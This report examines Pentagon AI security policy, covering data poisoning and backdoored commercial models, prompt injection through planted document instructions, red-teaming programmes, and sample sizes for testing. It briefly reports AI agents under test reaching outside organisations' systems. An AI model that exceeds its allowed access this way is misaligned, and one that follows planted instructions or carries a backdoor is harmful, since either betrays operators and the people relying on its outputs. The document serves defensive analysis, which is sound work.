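Hashes are even less useful for web-crawled data, which a developer's software collects by following links. Nobody has catalogued these pages in advance, so there is no earlier hash to compare. The agencies suggest relying on consensus instead, for example by trusting an image's caption only if it appears on many different sites. That would defeat an attacker who controls one site, but not a network of copied sites like Pravda. The agencies advise organisations that can't examine web-crawled data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. If the Pentagon applied that advice to the models it buys as well as to its own datasets, it would have to rule out nearly all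 the leading ones.

### The Pentagon's tailoring guide

The Pentagon's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* fits AI into the process the department uses to authorise any computer system. The second version (DoD, 2025), dated 14 July 2025, covers all AI, not just language models. It describes its content as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and leaves teams to choose the controls they consider appropriate and feasible.

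The process behind the guide is compulsory. Instruction 8510.01 (DoD, 2022) establishes the department's Risk Management Framework, which requires every system to have an authorization to operate. A team that departs from the standard controls must record why in the system's security plan. An inspector can therefore demand the authorization and the written reasons for any departure, but generally cannot require a particular AI safeguard from the guide.

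The guide covers a system's design and development, deployment and use, monitoring, and decommissioning. At the design stage, teams should document the origin and reliability of their data and hold suppliers to the department's security standards. During development, they should control access to the training environment and check the integrity of the data and the model. At deployment, they should add controls on accounts, inputs and outputs. They should monitor the system until it is retired, when they must dispose of the weights, test results and containers as well as the data.

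Seven groups share responsibility while a model is in development:

- data scientists and engineers, who prepare the data
- privacy officers, who check its origin and the legal limits on its use
- cybersecurity teams, who protect the data and models from theft and poisoning
- project, data and system owners, who decide who gets access
- AI teams, who design and build the model
- lawyers, who handle contracts and data-sharing agreements
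- end users and the people whom the data describes, who must follow the rules on collecting and using it

The authorizing official, a senior person who accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf, makes the final decision. This official should consider the model's performance but is not responsible for it.

The servers and software that host an AI model go through the full authorization process. The model does not need its own authorization and goes through a lighter process called Assess Only. The model's team collects evidence, including test results, purchase documents and a list of software components, and adds it to the host system's file. An assessor reviews the file before it goes to the authorizing official.

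Adding a model to an approved system therefore doesn't usually require a new authorization, although the official can demand one and should if the risk has changed. This makes sense for a minor update, but a new version of a language model may be easier to attack than the last. An inspector could check that each version had an assessment on file, but the department concedes it has no general standard for how much evidence is enough.

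According to the guide, an attacker may poison a model by adding new data, altering existing data or its labels, or corrupting the learning process itself, and may plant a backdoor that a later input activates. The recommended defences, which include access control, encryption, provenance checks and monitoring of the training run, suit a model the department trains itself. To guard against purchased models that are already poisoned, the guide relies on choosing trustworthy suppliers and assessing what they deliver.

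The guide gives prompt injection much less attention. It lists "injection attacks" among the threats to a deployed system without explaining them, and never uses the term "prompt injection". Some of the general controls it recommends for deployed models are still relevant, including input checks, output filters and limits on the flow of information. A team could cite the limits on information flow to justify a design like CaMeL, but it could also meet that recommendation with an ordinary network filter, which would not protect against a planted sentence.

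The DoD guide lists penetration testing, in which authorised people try to break into a system, among its controls for development but not for deployment or monitoring. After deployment, it calls for software scans, continuous monitoring and a review of controls at least once a year. The scans look for known software flaws, so they will not normally detect a model's tendency to follow instructions in a document. The joint guidance goes further, calling for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model.

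An authorizing official can even accept the risk of not monitoring a system at all, as long as the official documents and justifies the decision. For a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were each building a military AI system. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

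That survey concerned a different Pentagon document, a 2021 memo on responsible AI whose legal position is similar. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the memo was "not a department instruction". Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the memo. Staffing may be part of the reason, since the division that helps teach the memo's principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

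### Buying a model without seeing its training data

Every control on training data works only if someone can examine the data. The Pentagon cannot examine the training data for Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok, so it has to rely on substitutes, some of which require more trust in the vendor than others.

Supplier attestations are the main remedy in the joint guidance. Model developers should certify that their training data "did not contain any known compromised data", and buyers should be cautious about models without such a certificate. The word "known" weakens the certificate considerably, because a developer who has barely checked the data can sign it honestly. The NSA and its partners acknowledge that filtering at web scale is still a "best-effort endeavor" for which they can't prescribe exact methods. They also ask vendors to describe their filters and provide test results showing how well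 these work, which is more useful than a certificate alone because an inspector could evaluate the results.

The Pentagon has recently moved towards trusting its suppliers more in a related programme, which checks how contractors protect military information on their own networks. DoD's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* suspends the programme's next phase, due in November 2026, and relies on contractors' self-assessments and selected government inspections. The programme doesn't cover training data, but if the department struggles to arrange outside checks of ordinary networks, it will probably find it harder to arrange them for a vendor's training corpus.

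**Signed model files** can tie test results to a particular model, though they don't reveal poisoning either. If testers record the hash of the files they examined and the vendor later installs a new version, the hashes will differ and the old results no longer apply. An inspector could compare the hashes in minutes, provided the server operator truthfully reports which files are running.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires contract clauses to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system used for national security, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The department could use such a clause to refuse unannounced model changes. It would then have to approve security updates quickly, or its users would be left with weaknesses that the vendor had already fixed in a newer version.

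**Bills of materials** list a program's components, so that when someone finds a flaw in one, users can check whether their software contains that component. The Pentagon has begun to extend the idea to AI. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, covers software that staff write with AI assistance. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that teams must record the models, versions and "significant datasets" they used to generate or test the software. If a coding model later turns out to have a backdoor, the department could trace which programs were written with it.

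That record doesn't require a vendor to list its pretraining data. A complete list would include hundreds of millions of pages, few of which have a version number or an entry in any catalogue of known flaws. A shorter list of named collections and dates would be more practical, and would let the department identify affected models if researchers found poisoned data in a particular web archive. However, vendors often treat even that information as a trade secret.

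The instruction also makes the tailoring guide binding for one use. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, staff who develop the department's proprietary software may use only AI services that meet the guide's cybersecurity requirements and have formal approval. The services must allow audits, and their contracts must guarantee that government data won't be used to train public models or models outside the department. An inspector could verify the approval, audit access and contract terms, but would find it harder to judge whether a service meets the guide's requirements, because the guide leaves so much to discretion.

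**Controls on the military's own data** are the most dependable substitute, because the department can run and inspect them without a vendor's cooperation. In the example of the logistics officer's twelve readiness reports, each unit could sign its report, and the retrieval software could reject any file without a valid signature and log the files it accepts. An outsider could then no longer add a thirteenth report. A dishonest clerk could still sign a false stock figure, but the log would record which account signed it. The same method works for fine-tuning examples.

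The label is the weakest of these controls. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo in which the department blames outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" and proposes to use AI in managing them. Software may well label documents more consistently than overworked staff. But if a language model assigns the labels, an attacker could plant an instruction in a document to try to lower its label, so somebody should check a sample of the model's decisions by hand.

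**Tests of the finished model** can provide evidence about its pretraining without access to the data. They can reveal a backdoor but cannot prove that none exists, because nobody can try every possible trigger. Some methods also need the model's files.

The department should still require an attestation, since one is easy for a vendor to provide, but should not test less because it has one. The most defensible minimum is probably signed and logged data on the military's side, a recorded hash for every model version in use, and new tests whenever that hash changes. An inspector could check all of these without the vendor having to disclose its training data.

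### NIST's unfinished overlays

The tailoring guide takes its controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for all kinds of computer systems. NIST is now working on overlays for AI. An overlay is a fully specified selection of controls for a particular use, with instructions for applying them, so it could supply the detail that the Pentagon's guide lacks.

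Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to release a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), and asked for comments by 13 February. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts equipment failures, not language models.

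NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), showed no newer draft when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. The update changed the project's name because an executive order of 29 September directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST still plans overlays for language-model assistants, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. These would be the most relevant overlays for GenAI.mil, but they would be voluntary by default, since NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they need.

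The overlays will draw on NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which gives developers and testers a common vocabulary. The taxonomy separates indirect prompt injection from poisoning and from attacks that a user types directly. An inspector could therefore ask for test results on each category instead of accepting a general statement about "injection attacks". The taxonomy doesn't set a pass mark, so someone would still have to decide which results are good enough.

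In September 2025, ten weeks after the Pentagon's guide appeared, DoW's *Department of War Announces New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025) announced a replacement for the framework on which the guide depends. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) reports that the department criticised the old framework for relying too much on "static checklists and manual processes" and promised continuous monitoring instead. Continuous monitoring would suit language models, which change too often for a yearly review.

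It is unclear how much has changed so far. A chart in DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches each of the five new phases to steps of the old framework. In the summer of 2026 the department's websites still listed the tailoring guide and the 2022 instruction. According to UNDEF's *El Departamento de Defensa de EEUU reemplaza el modelo de gestión*, Georgianna Shea of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said she could not see how the new process addresses supply-chain vulnerabilities. These include poisoned commercial models.

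Binding rules could come from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body whose list of controls the Pentagon already has to use. Under the June memorandum, the committee and the White House budget office must issue policy on governing AI, Mondaq reports. If the committee adopted a finished NIST overlay for language models, teams could no longer choose freely among the overlay's controls, and inspectors would have a fixed list to check against.

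## Red-teaming inside the Pentagon: programmes, capacity and sample sizes

An inspector can check that a model has been tested, but testing it takes skilled people and many attempts. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to make a system fail as an adversary would. The Pentagon's best-documented red-teaming of language models tested medical chatbots. Its more ambitious programme for battlefield AI excludes language models, and the tests before ChatGPT was added to GenAI.mil apparently focused on the environment around the model.

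### Medical chatbots, drones and ChatGPT Mil

In January 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, announced the results of an exercise it had run with Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) reports that more than 200 volunteers, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three well-known language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They simulated realistic situations with invented patients and produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to demographics.

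Clinicians are the right people for this work because an engineer could easily accept a fluent summary that omits a dangerous drug interaction. But the 800 findings, about four per participant, can't be converted into a failure rate because the department did not publish the number of attempts. The rate would be 10% if participants made 8,000 attempts, but only 1% if they made 80,000. Officials also did not say how many findings were serious or how many were duplicates. The organisers hid the models' names to avoid bias, and a spokesperson did not reveal them afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the three is related to a model now on GenAI.mil.

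The participants also acted as ordinary users. A foreign intelligence service would more likely hide an instruction in a patient's record and wait for a doctor to request a summary, and officials did not mention testing for this.

The CDAO planned to turn the results into test sets for evaluating future vendors, and to write a playbook for other parts of the department to run their own exercises. The playbook is probably more useful, because developers can train a model to pass a fixed test. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) lists the programme office for defence healthcare systems among the partners, so the findings could at least go directly to people who manage such systems.

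SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a 24-month programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build a template for a lasting AI red team. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says nobody has a well-developed way to assess AI systems already deployed on the battlefield. Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model.

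SABER's red team must attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones in field exercises of at least seven days. It must get access to a system as well as fool it, for example by hacking a camera to corrupt its images or by placing a printed patch where the camera will see it. The organisers vary the team's knowledge of its target and access to it, from full to almost none, and measure the computing power the team uses. They also plan to test poisoned data pipelines. The exercises should show which laboratory attacks still work in the field and how much effort they take.

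In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), DARPA told a prospective bidder that language models were out of scope, so the programme will reveal little about chatbots. It covers discriminative AI, which sorts or recognises things, for example by identifying whether an image shows a truck. DARPA expects some skills from attacking language models to carry over to SABER, and SABER's methods for organising a red team would presumably carry over to language models.

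The work is also at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. The contract database HigherGov lists it as running until the end of January 2028. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May and said part of its task was to protect systems from attack. However, DARPA's own answers say that SABER will give the defenders feedback, but that making their systems more robust is outside its scope. DARPA must also approve any publication, so the public may never see the success rates.

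The former official who described the tests before ChatGPT Mil's launch also told Nextgov that preparing a model includes anticipating what users will ask of it. That work, along with the search for ways into or out of the environment, could show that the service is separate from the commercial one and handles expected requests. To measure how often attacks through hostile documents succeed, testers would have had to plant such documents and count how many worked, and no official has published such a count.

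People may also use the models in ways that expected requests don't cover. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov they do not want models on GenAI.mil used for combat. Yet Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, while a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. A test built around travel forms and maintenance paperwork would not show whether a planted sentence can change a supply route in such an order.

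### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers try an attack *n* times and it never works. If its true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of that clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a run with no successes would happen less than 5% of the time.

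| Trials, none successful | 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A team that plants an instruction in 20 readiness reports and finds that the model never follows it has ruled out only success rates above 14%. Even a limit of 0.1% would not be too strict. If each copy of a hostile email has an independent 0.1% chance of working, an attacker who sends it to 700 people will succeed at least once about half the time.

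Showing that the attack success rate is below 0.1% for each of ten scenarios on each of GenAI.mil's three products takes 3,000 trials per scenario and product, or 10 × 3 × 3,000 = 90,000 in total. Testers have to repeat them all after an update to all three products. If the 200 participants in the medical exercise shared the work, each would run 450 trials. At five minutes per trial, the 90,000 trials would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's working time.

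The 90,000 is also a minimum, because a single success raises the requirement for that scenario and model from 3,000 trials to about 4,740. If all 30 combinations had a true rate of exactly 0.1%, one or two would probably still show no successes by chance. To be 95% confident about all 30 at once, testers would need roughly 6,400 trials for each, or 192,000 in total.

Independence is harder to achieve than volume. Testers often produce thousands of trials by rewording a few attacks, and the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

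*n*_effective = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each attack and *ρ* is how closely their results agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With 30 attacks in 100 versions each and a *ρ* of 0.2, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 144 independent trials. The upper bound is 2.1%, about twenty times higher than if all 3,000 trials were independent.

Even a perfect sample can bound the success rate only for the kinds of attack it contains. If one wording in a million defeats the model nearly every time, 3,000 wordings drawn at random have a 99.7% chance of missing it, and the testers would then report a success rate below 0.1%. An attacker who finds that wording will use it every time. Backdoors pose the same problem because random prompts almost never contain the trigger. The bound therefore holds only for an opponent who picks attacks at random from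 the testers' list, not for an adaptive attacker who looks for attacks missing from it.

### Fewer testers

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs the independent office that checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in a Department of Defense memo of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that were not required by law and made it harder for the department to get the best systems to troops quickly.

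Figures for the size of the cut differ because they cover different things. Military Times (2025) counted the people working in the office, whom Hegseth's plan would reduce from 94 to 46. The GAO counted authorised civilian posts, which the order cut from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. That would be over $6 million for each of the 48 departures, so most of the saving presumably comes from the contractor support that Hegseth ended at the same time.

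The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of that decline is harmless, because it reflects programmes that had finished testing or merged with others. But the remaining officers told the GAO that they now cover more weapons each, often outside their field. The GAO warned of a higher risk of undetected faults but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with one.

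Critics reject the financial case. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the cost of faulty weapons will far exceed the savings. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous" in October 2025 and saw no evidence that the department had assessed their operational consequences.

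Hegseth has defended faster buying in general by saying that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument has some merit when the weapon already in service is worse than an imperfect replacement, but it depends on testing being the cause of the delay. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a GAO review of companies that bring complex products to market quickly, partly by involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely omit both practices.

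The cuts matter here because, less than two months before Hegseth's memo, DARPA had named DOT&E as one of the offices it expected to take over SABER's methods. None of this shows that anyone stopped testing GenAI.mil, since DOT&E mainly oversees weapons.

The CDAO is short of people too. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The council coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the responsible-AI staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

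The department's 2026 pilots, in which AI agents automate authorization paperwork, could reduce some of the delay in approval, which can take up to two years. But the agents only collect evidence that others have produced. If approvals get faster and testing does not, more systems will wait for the same few testers or go into service untested. An agent that reads vendors' documents is also a target for prompt injection, because a sentence planted in a document could make it record a missing control as present.

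### Automated attackers

Software is the only practical way to run 90,000 trials at every update. At 20 seconds each, they would take 500 hours one after another, or five hours if a hundred ran at once. An automated attacker can also devise new attacks. OpenAI's program, for example, came up with the email that made a browser agent send a resignation letter.

In the twelve-defence study, the automated attacker failed in nine of the 29 scenarios that people beat. A department that relied on automated attacks alone would have classed those nine as safe. Hundreds of people took part, but a foreign intelligence service can also assign many people.

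The result also depends on the attacking model, since Google's cooperating agents succeeded in far fewer scenarios when they ran on a weaker one. Testers who use a small attacking model to save money will get reassuring results that are very weak evidence of security, so every test record should name the attacker and its budget.

The 3/*n* rule does not apply directly to such a search, because each attempt builds on the one before. Testers can instead treat each scenario as one trial and report the share of scenarios beaten within a fixed number of attempts. If an attacker made 320 attempts at each of 100 independently chosen scenarios and beat none of them, the upper bound on that share would be 3% for that attacker and that number of attempts.

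Testers usually need another program to check whether each attack worked, and its errors affect the statistics. If it detects only a share *s* of real successes, the upper bound rises to 3/(*s* × *n*). If *s* is 80%, testers need 3,750 trials instead of 3,000. False alarms also take up time, though less. If one trial in 1,000 produces a false alarm, a person would have to check 90 of them after a run of 90,000 trials.

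Scoring software has the most difficulty when harm is a matter of judgement. It can easily detect that an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but it would struggle to determine whether a summary has treated one group of patients less carefully than another, or whether a missing sentence about fuel would change a commander's decision. It therefore makes sense for people who know the work to find new kinds of attack, and for software to vary and repeat them after every change to the system.

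### Accidents during testing

Realistic tests can do damage. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached outside organisations' systems, and Anthropic then temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. Such a halt is prudent, but it leaves models less fully tested. A military programme therefore needs containment rules before it starts.

The test network should block all outside connections except those on a short approved list, using equipment the agent cannot reach. Telling the agent to stay within bounds is not enough, because the test is meant to show whether it follows instructions. The accounts and passwords on the network should be fake. A person should watch each run and be able to stop it, and somebody should be responsible for warning any outsider the run affects.

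Military tests carry their own risks. If testers plant an instruction to cancel a fuel delivery, they must connect the agent to a copy of the supply system, or a unit may go without fuel. Poisoned documents must stay out of the live library and any collection that a contractor might later use for training. Testers should mark each document and record its hash so that they can find and remove every exact copy afterwards.

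### What a continuous programme needs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the CDAO set safety thresholds for purchases, repeat benchmarks throughout a model's life and allow red-teaming before deployment. That is a reasonable start, but a red team that finishes before deployment cannot test the tools and documents that users connect later.

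Testers should repeat the tests after any change to the model, its standing instructions, its filters, the collections it searches or the tools it can use, and after the release of a much stronger attacking model. Running all 90,000 trials each time would be wasteful. A quick set of 300 trials for each of the 30 combinations, 9,000 in all, would show whether success rates had risen above 1%, and they could save the full set for a new model version. Speed matters because the Pentagon wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their release, while ChatGPT Mil took nearly seven months.

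Testers should not work for the people whose product they test. The CDAO now has both jobs. It organised the medical exercise, and the Department of War named it in the ChatGPT Mil release as one of two offices that will expand the use of commercial AI. DOT&E has the necessary independence under an act of Congress, but it would need more staff and people who understand language models.

Testers should have different levels of access, as they do in SABER. Some should know only what an outsider could learn, while others should see the standing instructions, filter scores and logs, because an insider or a patient spy may eventually obtain them. For vendors' models, the contract has to require this access, since a company can otherwise refuse to show how its filters work.

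The department has good reason to keep the details of a working attack secret, since others could misuse them, but much less reason to withhold the number of trials, the number of successes, the date and the model version. Those four facts would let Congress and the public calculate an upper bound on the attack's success rate without learning how to carry it out. However, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported at the end of August that the department was ending its public reports on weapons testing. Whatever it publishes, the department should tell users of one model about attacks found on another, because successful injections often transfer between models.

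A named official should also have the power to suspend a model, or just one part of it, such as web search or the ability to send email. Representative Don Bacon complained in May 2025 that the Pentagon has plenty of leaders but too little clarity about who is responsible for what, Military Times reports, and the responsible-AI council still had no charter when the GAO examined it. GenAI.mil now has three products, so the decision to suspend one is easier because users still have the others.

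Findings need a deadline for repair. SABER leaves repairs to others, so a programme that copies its methods must also assign someone to make them. Microsoft took about four months to finish fixing EchoLeak. A reasonable rule would be to disable the affected function within a day if an attack can leak data or trigger an action, and to give the vendor 30 days for a lasting repair. If the vendor misses the deadline, the function stays off. The red team should repeat the original attack and try new versions of it before anyone switches the function back on.

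## The US defence authorization acts: what Congress has required

Congress has come closest to ordering a programme of that kind in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Congress passes such an act every year to authorise defence spending and to instruct the Pentagon on many other subjects. The 2026 act requires a department-wide policy on AI security and security rules for contractors, but its main security provisions let the department decide how often to test its models and who should test them. A bill for 2027 would fill some of these gaps, but Congress had not finished it by mid-November 2026.

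### Sections 1512 and 1513

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a policy on the security of the department's AI. According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, the policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, model tampering and supply-chain attacks. It must also cover model extraction, in which someone copies a model's abilities by querying it at length, and serialization attacks, which hide a harmful program in the file that stores a model. This list is a clear advance on the Pentagon's tailoring guide, which never mentions prompt injection by name. The policy must also include staff training requirements and standards for "governance, testing, auditing, and monitoring".

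The same section required a review of current practice and a report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in the department's defences and any further powers or money the department needs. It must also assess the risks of unauthorised AI software, which would include the personal chatbot subscriptions that some staff find faster than GenAI.mil.

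Section 1513 concerns companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary must develop a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft, incident reporting and continuous monitoring. The Secretary must then amend the defence procurement rules, "or take other similar action", to require contractors to follow the framework. The strictest requirements should give the most capable systems about the same protection as national security systems.

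Section 1513 defines the technology it covers to include the data used to develop a system, along with the model's weights and source code. This gives the Pentagon a legal basis for telling vendors how to protect training data that it cannot inspect itself. The department could, for example, require hash checks on downloaded web pages or a second person's approval of fine-tuning examples. The section does not oblige vendors to hand over the data, so the department would still need audits or test results to know whether they had complied.

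When writing the contract rules, the Secretary must weigh how much they would slow AI development and deployment against how much they would reduce security risks. The rules must also be narrowly tailored to what each contractor does, so a company that only hosts a model should not have to meet requirements meant for the company that trained it.

| Requirement | Deadline | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
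| Department-wide AI security policy (1512) | 16 June 2026 | How often to test, and who tests |
| Report on current practice (1512) | 31 August 2026 | Whether the public may read it |
| Security framework for contractors (1513) | None | Whether monitoring includes attacks on the model |
| Contract rules imposing the framework (1513) | None | How much security to give up for speed |
| Progress update to Congress (1513) | 16 June 2026 | What happens if there is little progress |

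Neither section mentions red-teaming or sets a frequency for tests. The department could comply with section 1512 by requiring one round of tests before a model enters service and regular reviews of the server logs afterwards. Nobody would then have to check whether the vendor's next version follows an instruction planted in a readiness report. Section 1513 calls for continuous monitoring, but monitoring under the Pentagon's existing process doesn't involve attacking the model.

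### Stricter rules in the same act

Section 1521 of the 2026 act sets mandatory timelines for officials to authorise cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Sections 1512 and 1513, however, set no deadline for retesting a system after approval.

Section 1507 requires the Secretary to give Congress a specified certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing. This protects some existing testers from cuts like those at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, but it doesn't require them to test language models.

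Section 1509 limits spending on a programme to connect the services' command systems until the Secretary provides a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. Section 1532 is stricter and bans AI from DeepSeek and from countries including China and Russia, except under case-by-case waivers. It is much harder for an inspector to judge whether an approved American model is secure enough than to enforce a ban on a named company.

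Section 1533 could supply the missing detail on testing. It directs the Secretary to set up a team drawn from several offices to write a framework for assessing all the department's AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, and the team could use it to require new tests after every model update.

Under other sections of the act, the National Security Agency must write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The intelligence agencies must also have policies on testing standards for common uses of AI. The Congressional Research Service's list of qualities for those tests includes safety, fairness and trustworthiness, but not resistance to attack. A model that summarises ordinary documents accurately could score well on those qualities and still follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

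### What the department has delivered

In August 2026, three weeks before the section 1512 report was due, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* said the report could matter far beyond the Pentagon. Another opinion article in the same paper, *Binders won't stop bullets*, noted that the mid-June deadline for the update on section 1513 had passed.

Neither the section 1512 policy nor the report appears to be public, but this doesn't prove that the department missed its deadlines. The act requires the report and the section 1513 update to go to congressional committees, but does not require anyone to publish them. The department may also have good reason to restrict a document that lists the department's own weaknesses. Congress set no deadline for the contractor framework or the contract rules, so the department cannot yet be late with either.

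The public can therefore judge the department only by the little it has published. The tailoring guide is older than the act. The September 2026 instruction makes the guide binding but covers only people who write the department's own programs, so it does not protect an officer who uploads readiness reports to GenAI.mil.

### The suspended contractor scheme

Congress told the department to base the section 1513 framework on existing schemes as far as feasible. One of these is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers contractors' own networks. CMMC's first phase began in November 2025 and relies on companies to assess themselves. In the second phase, many contractors would have needed an assessment by an approved outside firm before winning a contract.

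On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase, which was due to start on 10 November (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed the programme's "prohibitive compliance costs" and its burden on small businesses. She also said there were too few assessors to finish the work by November (War Department, 2026). GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) had warned in March that factors outside the department's control could impede the programme.

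During the suspension, contractors must still follow the existing controls for sensitive information and report cyber incidents, according to the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). But programme managers may now ask only for self-assessments under the scheme, not outside assessments, according to the National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. Contracting officers must remove the outside assessments from contracts that already include them. The government can still inspect selected companies.

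Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*, a law firm's summary, cites official estimates that about 76,000 businesses would each need an outside assessment costing roughly $105,000 to $118,000. One round for all of them would cost $8–9 billion. The summary also mentions a proposal in the 2027 defence bill for $50 million in grants to help small and non-traditional contractors pay for this. The grants would cover fewer than 500 full assessments.

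Outside assessment accounts for only part of the cost of compliance. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, reports Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment, and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, the suspension would save contractors about a third of the cost while removing much of the scheme's independence.

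Contractors' behaviour since July offers some evidence of what happens when the government defers a requirement. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey in which 78.2% of contractors said they already had outside certification or were still working towards it, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. The survey came from Redspin, a company in the certification business, and companies that care about certification were probably more likely to answer. Large contractors can also require assessments themselves, and only 23.3% of those surveyed were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors.

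CMMC covers the contractor's network, so it would not have measured a model's resistance to prompt injection even with outside assessors. It matters to section 1513 mainly as an existing way to check contractors. If the department added AI requirements to the scheme now, vendors would mostly assess themselves, and the twelve-defence study showed how far developers can overrate their own defences.

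The review could still produce something better suited to AI. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received over 1,100 responses and that more than half supported the pause. Davies said that CMMC should rely less on assessments at a single point in time, which is a sound criticism, especially for language models. By late October the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). More frequent checks would be an improvement if someone outside the company did at least some of them.

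### Presidential and Pentagon directives

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy gave speed a high priority. According to Lawfare, the strategy says to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a Barrier Removal Board to target anything that slows AI down. Lawfare suggests that the department may therefore apply the section 1533 assessment framework with less attention to safety than Congress's wording implies. The board could treat a long test as a barrier and remove it, unless it counts a model's vulnerability to attack as a barrier to using the model in war.

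Lawfare finds that Congress and the Pentagon agree more on security than on other issues. Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely, and section 1512 has a similar purpose. It is therefore reasonable to hope that security tests will survive even if other checks are dropped.

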